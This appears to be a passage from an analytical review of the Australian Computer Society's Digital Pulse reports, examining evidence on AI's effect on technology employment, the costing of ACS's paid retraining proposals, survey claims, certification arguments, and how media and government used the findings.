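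Deloitte's 2023 ranking put test engineers, systems analysts and programmers among the workers most exposed to AI, but most of them are in occupational groups that grew. If high exposure led quickly to job losses, these workers should have been among the first affected. The changes in employment fit better with Jobs and Skills Australia's automation scores, which are highest for clerical work. But the trades group includes support technicians and telecommunications equipment installers, and chatbots can't do physical installation work.

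DEWR's broader July 2026 study found slower growth in the more exposed occupations, but no widespread upheaval. This makes it less likely that AI is destroying technology jobs on a large scale, though it could still be having a modest effect on administration and sales.

The study can't show what caused the 2025 fall. Occupations with high automation scores may be growing slowly for older reasons, such as online self-service and ordinary office software. DEWR also compared occupations across the whole economy. The administration group in Digital Pulse covers anyone with a non-technical job at a technology company, so it can shrink because telecommunications companies are cutting staff.

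A weak economy is the main alternative to AI as an explanation for lower demand for technology workers, and Deloitte favoured it in 2025. Vacancies fell from 5% of technology employment in 2022 to 2% in January 2025, according to ACS, while growth in technology jobs slowed to about the private-sector average. Deloitte named AI as another possible factor because advertisements for software programmers had fallen by 10% in a year. It suggested that businesses were using generative AI to support experienced developers, which reduced the need for others. If so, the effect would appear in hiring before it appeared in total employment.

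Employers' responses to the ABS survey suggest that AI's effect on vacancies was still small in August 2026. The decline in vacancies is also hard to reconcile with claims of a general shortage of technology workers, because employers who can't find staff usually have many unfilled jobs. By early 2025, technology employers had far fewer unfilled jobs than three years before. There could still be shortages in particular specialities, such as cyber security.

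### The case for long-term growth

ACS expects demand for technology workers to recover. In its guide for these workers, ACS argues that demand remains strong but that employers increasingly want people who combine technical expertise with communication and judgement. In the 2026 press release, ACS says Australia will need people to build, govern and secure AI systems, and forecasts that technology employment will grow twice as fast as overall employment.

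The economic argument for this, given in the 2025 edition, is that when AI makes software cheaper to write, businesses will commission more of it, including programs that were not worth the cost before. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if demand grows enough. If AI doubles what each programmer can produce, demand for software has to double just to keep the number of programmers steady.

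The latest figures don't yet support the optimistic case. In the 2025 financial year the technology sector's contribution to the economy grew by 5% after inflation, and technology exports grew by 13%, while the technology workforce was flat. The comparison is rough because more than half of technology workers are employed outside the sector, but it shows that the industry can expand without a matching rise in technology jobs. The roughly $50 billion of data-centre projects in New South Wales that ACS mentions won't necessarily bring a matching rise either, because much of that money will go on buildings and equipment.

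But Deloitte has also forecast too few technology workers. In 2019, ACS published Deloitte's forecast of 792,000 by 2024, and the actual count was about 190,000 higher. The 2035 forecast could be just as wrong, and could also be too low.

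## Retraining proposals and how media and government used the reports

Every edition since 2023 has proposed some form of paid retraining for technology work. The first proposal, the Career Transition Scheme, had the most detailed costing, which relies on an optimistic assumption about what trainees would earn.

### The Career Transition Scheme

In the 2023 edition, ACS proposed that the federal government pay people over 30 to study technology for six months. Each would get about $23,000, slightly more than the minimum wage for the same period. ACS argued that existing support was too low for people with established careers. Austudy, a means-tested allowance for older students, paid $280 a week, while the minimum wage was $812.60.

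The scheme would begin with a trial of 1,000 people. If that went well, it could take 5,000 a year for the next nine years:

1,000 + (9 × 5,000) = 46,000 people

ACS estimated that the scheme would cost about $700 million over the decade and bring more than $3 billion in benefits, with extra tax revenue roughly covering the cost. In the proposal's heading, the $3 billion is due "by 2030", but the calculation covers ten years. Even if the scheme had started in 2024, only 31,000 people would have entered it by the end of 2030.

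Paying 46,000 people $23,000 each would cost $1.06 billion. ACS counted only the cost beyond allowances such as Austudy, which would pay each person $7,280 over six months. Subtracting those allowances leaves $723 million, close to the published figure.

However, this assumes that the trainees would otherwise have been students on Austudy. ACS designed the scheme for working professionals, most of whom would otherwise have stayed in their jobs and claimed nothing. The government saves no Austudy on them, so the true cost is probably closer to $1.06 billion, plus administration and the lost income tax on their wages.

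### Would trainees earn the technology premium?

ACS based the benefit partly on a wage premium of $11,336 a year, the average wage gap between technology workers and professional services workers in 2022. The table shows what that premium would be worth within the ten years, before discounting for the delay.

| Assumption | Extra wages over ten years |
|---|---|
| Every trainee earns the full premium from the year they enter the scheme | $2.66 billion |
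| Every trainee earns it from the following year | $2.14 billion |
| Half of trainees earn it from the following year | $1.07 billion |

Even the unrealistically generous first row falls short of $3 billion. ACS also counted gains in business productivity but didn't say how large they were. It may have included wages earned after the decade ends, which would be reasonable, since the premium would be worth $521 million a year once all 46,000 people had it. The $3 billion is therefore possible, but only if nearly everyone finishes the course, finds a technology job and earns the average premium.

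That seems unlikely. The average technology worker has years of experience, and an accountant who becomes a junior programmer after six months of study could easily take a pay cut. People from lower-paid jobs might gain more than the average. In the 2025 edition, ACS cited research for RMIT Online, a provider of online courses, that found women who retrain for technology jobs could earn $31,000 more a year. But the same edition put the completion rate for vocational technology courses at only 47%. A stipend would probably help more people finish, though not all of them.

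Some trainees would also have changed careers without the money. According to the 2024 edition, people moving from other occupations already made up more than half of new technology workers. ACS estimated that 26,000 people a year would need to switch if current trends continued. If many of the 5,000 annual places went to people who would have switched anyway, the scheme would add far fewer workers than it paid to train.

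Finding a tech job has also become harder since ACS made the proposal. Information Age's *Tech job vacancies plunge 15pc in a year* (2026) reported that vacancies fell by 5,000, which implies that roughly 28,000 remained. Information Age's *Only six tech jobs now face worker shortages in Australia* (2026) reported that fewer technology occupations had staff shortages. Trainees would be competing for the remaining vacancies with new graduates and experienced workers who had lost their jobs.

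The scheme could still be worth trying. Suppose someone earning $90,000 gives up six months' pay, or $45,000, to retrain. At the full premium, they would recover that loss in about four years, which makes retraining a good investment for a 35-year-old but a poor one for a 62-year-old. The best part of the proposal is the trial, because following 1,000 people would show how many found technology jobs and what they earned.

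But the scheme would train only 46,000 people, or 0.4% of the 11.2 million ACS said would need some reskilling. It would also train them for technology jobs, which Deloitte had ranked among the most exposed to AI. ACS suggested that a similar scheme could serve other occupations with skills gaps, but didn't reserve places for people whose jobs AI threatens. The proposal makes more sense as a response to a shortage of technology workers than as protection against AI.

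### The other 2023 costings

ACS made six other recommendations in 2023:

- a national digital skills strategy
- education organised around skills instead of occupations
- a target of 500,000 women in technology by 2030
- more support for skilled migrants
- technology mentoring in schools
- an online platform to match workers with employers

Two other costings have weaknesses similar to those in the Career Transition Scheme's costing. ACS valued the matching platform at $680 million a year by multiplying the same $11,336 premium by 60,000 people. It also estimated that better technology education would add about $150 million to graduates' salaries by finding jobs for 1,400 graduates who don't end up working in their field. That is about $107,000 each, so ACS appears to have counted a full salary as the gain for every graduate, although many would have had other jobs.

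### From stipends to wage subsidies

In 2024, ACS replaced the stipend with "Earn While You Learn", a $24,000 wage subsidy for people who gain technology skills while working. Business and government would share the cost. This is a better design, because trainees keep an income and already have an employer. It also gives the employer a reason to choose useful training. But ACS didn't give the number of places or the total cost, so readers can't compare the proposal's value with the 2023 scheme's.

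ACS justified the subsidy by writing that half of workers considering a move into technology named a lack of digital skills as a barrier, but the report gives the figure as 38% three pages earlier.

The 2025 Digital Pulse report repeated the proposal with better evidence. In that year's survey, 43% of workers said work commitments prevented them from retraining, and 36% named the cost. A subsidy for training during working hours would address both problems. However, only 20% of workers outside technology agreed that digital skills had led to a higher salary, compared with 60% of technology workers, so many people might gain little from training unless they also changed jobs.

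ACS proposed that industry associations encourage employers to create more entry-level cyber security jobs. This is sensible, since training beginners achieves little if employers only want experienced staff. The scale of the need is less clear, because ACS put the number of cyber security workers at about 10,000 in the 2024 edition and 137,500 in the 2025 edition. The later count evidently uses a much broader definition, as the forecast beside it includes compliance specialists and chief information officers.

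By 2026, the proposal had become a pilot of "earn while you learn" digital cadetships. ACS paired it with a national target for 20% of entry-level technology hires to come through alternative pathways (routes other than a university degree) by 2030. In the same press release, ACS reported that 40% of people who entered the technology workforce in the past five years had come through alternative pathways. New entrants include experienced people changing careers, so the two percentages may not be comparable. But unless the definitions differ a lot, Australia has already passed the target.

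The most expensive proposal in the 2026 report is a one-year, $1 billion incentive for small and medium businesses to invest in AI. Businesses with turnover under $50 million would get a 50% tax deduction for spending on AI training, strategy and technology. Businesses can normally deduct these costs already, so the 50% is presumably on top of the usual deduction. A company that spent $10,000 would then deduct an extra $5,000, saving $1,250 at a 25% tax rate. A company without taxable profits would save nothing that year. Companies could claim the deduction for software without spending anything on training, so the incentive might speed up AI adoption without training workers to use it.

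### The survey evidence for AI training

In 2024, ACS also proposed that industry associations run generative AI training suited to their industries, with support from Jobs and Skills Australia. It wanted universities and vocational colleges to teach AI in the most affected fields, and business advisers to help companies use it responsibly.

The evidence came mostly from Deloitte's survey that May. Of the technology workers surveyed, 64% were trying to develop AI skills, double the share among workers outside technology and professional services. Two in five had encountered an ethical issue when using AI at work, such as outdated information or a lack of accountability. Only 45% thought their workplace had appropriate ways to identify and deal with such issues.

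For the last result, ACS reported that 55% of employees "do not believe" their workplace has the right settings. That group may include people who were unsure. Later in the edition, ACS mistakenly reversed the finding, writing that "just 55% of employees believe" their workplace has the right settings.

ACS also used the survey to argue for the role of associations like itself. In the survey, 84% of ACS members had sought to develop their digital skills, compared with 36% of workers who belonged to no industry association. People who care about their careers are more likely to join, so this gap doesn't show that membership makes people learn. The sample of members may also have been small, since ACS recruited only 3% of respondents, or about 57 people.

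The 2025 survey found that 77% of technology workers and 51% of other workers considered at least one of their digital skills insufficient for their job. AI was among the most common gaps in both groups. ACS then claimed that 60% of the Australian workforce felt inadequately skilled in using AI to analyse data. That figure must be wrong, because the share of workers who lack one particular skill can't be higher than the share who lack at least one. The 60% probably covers only people whose jobs require that skill.

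ACS also wrote that more than two-thirds of workers planned to develop AI skills within a year. The same edition reported that only 37% of workers outside technology planned to develop or maintain digital skills of any kind over the next one to two years. Technology workers made up nearly two-thirds of the sample but about 7% of the workforce, so the higher figure mostly reflects their plans.

The surveys support the case for AI training, especially for people who already use AI at work. They don't show how many Australians need it, or that industry associations would be the best providers.

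### The case for professional standards

In 2026, ACS's main argument was that Australia needs to know who is competent to run AI systems. "Anybody can put an AI model into a hospital," said its chief executive, Prins Ralston. He pointed out that the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act treats staff negligence as a hazard, but that the rules under it test only whether workers can be trusted, not whether they are qualified.

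This argument is reasonable, because a hospital that buys an AI system may have nobody who can judge whether it is safe, and a recognised qualification would help it find someone. ACS also wants employers and governments to use common skill standards such as the Skills Framework for the Information Age (SFIA), an international system for describing technology skills. Workers can move between employers more easily if both describe the same skill the same way.

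However, ACS would benefit directly if governments made SFIA part of their hiring and procurement rules, as it recommended in 2026. ACS helps organisations adopt SFIA, and demand for that service would probably grow. The 2025 edition includes a case study that presents SFIA through an interview with an ACS manager whose job is to provide this help. According to the case study, ACS works with each organisation for 12 months.

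Several earlier proposals also matched what ACS offers. In 2023, it suggested that ACS and other associations help assess whether technology courses are current, and cited its own Professional Year programme as a model for supporting migrants. In 2024, it proposed certifying migrants' existing skills. Some overlap is natural because ACS knows these fields well, but governments should get advice on such proposals from someone who wouldn't be paid to carry them out.

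The evidence for certification is also thin. ACS reported that SFIA-accredited training brings an average wage premium of 7.3%, or $8,600 a year. In its press release, ACS didn't say whether it had accounted for other differences between workers with and without this training. Higher pay also isn't evidence of safer systems. To justify compulsory certification, ACS would need to show that certified workers make fewer serious mistakes, or at least that existing checks miss incompetent workers.

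Compulsory certification could also make it harder to enter the profession while ACS is trying to open new routes into it. ACS's president, Beau Tydd, argued that common standards help people from these routes prove their skills. That is true if certification is cheap and tests ability, but much less so if it requires expensive courses. The press release opens by calling for mandatory certification, but the eight recommendations it lists mention only consistent standards, so it is unclear how far ACS wants to go.

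### From findings to headlines

ACS's publicity exaggerated some of the findings before any journalist saw them. The clearest case is the 2023 press release *New South Wales workers face AI threat*. It reported that "AI and other Critical technologies" would affect 96% of the state's workers, but the headline named only AI and called it a threat. The figure includes workers the technologies would help as well as those they might replace.

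The release contains other mistakes. ACS wrote that half of Australian businesses would be using AI, data analytics and robotics by the end of the decade. In the report, around half of businesses expected to use each of AI, data analytics and the Internet of Things by 2030, but only 15% expected to use advanced robotics. The release is also dated 11 March 2023, which can't be correct because the survey for the edition it announces ran in May and June that year.

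Publicity for a report by RMIT Online repeated the figure of 86% of occupations, saying they "will be affected" without explaining that an occupation counts if only one of its skills is affected. Deloitte Access Economics also worked on that report, so the repetition isn't independent confirmation.

ACS also misstated the 2023 findings in a later edition of Digital Pulse. The 2024 edition correctly repeated the estimate for all eight technologies, but in 2025 ACS wrote that they could augment or automate "95% of occupations". The original estimate counted workers, not occupations, and used a one-fifth threshold that ACS left out in 2025. The 2023 edition is therefore the best source for the estimate.

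In 2026, the emphasis moved from AI's effects on everyone to the shrinking technology workforce. ACS's press release announced a "historic tech workforce decline" at the top, then two paragraphs later called the same 0.3% fall "short-term volatility". Information Age's *'Very disheartening'* (2026), about technology professionals struggling to find work, reported growing pessimism as the workforce shrank. Information Age belongs to ACS, so this isn't outside coverage, but the publication has run news of falling vacancies and fewer shortages that weakens ACS's case for more technology workers.

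### Government use

The clearest sign of government interest is that Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Defence, launched the 2026 edition on 11 August and contributed a written statement. He called the report "a timely contribution" to choices facing governments, industry and educators, and wrote that people need "education, training and recognised professional skills". The last phrase is close to ACS's own language. But in the passage ACS quoted, Marles didn't commit the government to any of the eight recommendations.

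The Tasmanian government hosts a copy of the 2024 edition of Digital Pulse on its digital services website. ACS said it was working with the New South Wales government on the Digital Skills and Workforce Compact, a seven-year partnership of government, employers and educators. These links show that officials know about Digital Pulse, but not that it changed a policy.

Several of ACS's proposals do resemble government policy, but in the clearest cases the policy came first:

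- **Alternative pathways:** Members of the New South Wales compact had already pledged to fill 20% of entry-level technology jobs this way by 2030. In 2025, ACS proposed extending the pledge to the whole country.
- **A national skills framework:** Jobs and Skills Australia was already developing one when ACS asked the government to speed it up and align it with a framework such as SFIA.
- **Help for businesses adopting AI:** When ACS recommended AI advisory services in 2024, the federal government already had a programme of AI Adopt Centres for smaller businesses.
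- **A national AI strategy:** The federal government was preparing a National AI Capability Plan when ACS called for a strategy on sovereign AI, meaning AI that Australia develops and controls itself.

ACS describes these policies but doesn't claim that Digital Pulse led to them. The series may have helped keep them on the agenda, but a resemblance isn't enough to show that, particularly when ACS was building on work the government had already begun.

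Among the proposals ACS costed in detail, paid retraining is the most clearly its own, but it appears to have had little success. Three years after proposing 46,000 places, ACS was still asking for a pilot. The federal government does pay for technology training through free vocational courses, with funding for 500,000 places across all fields from 2023 to 2026. But that policy removes course fees and doesn't replace lost wages, as the Career Transition Scheme was meant to do.
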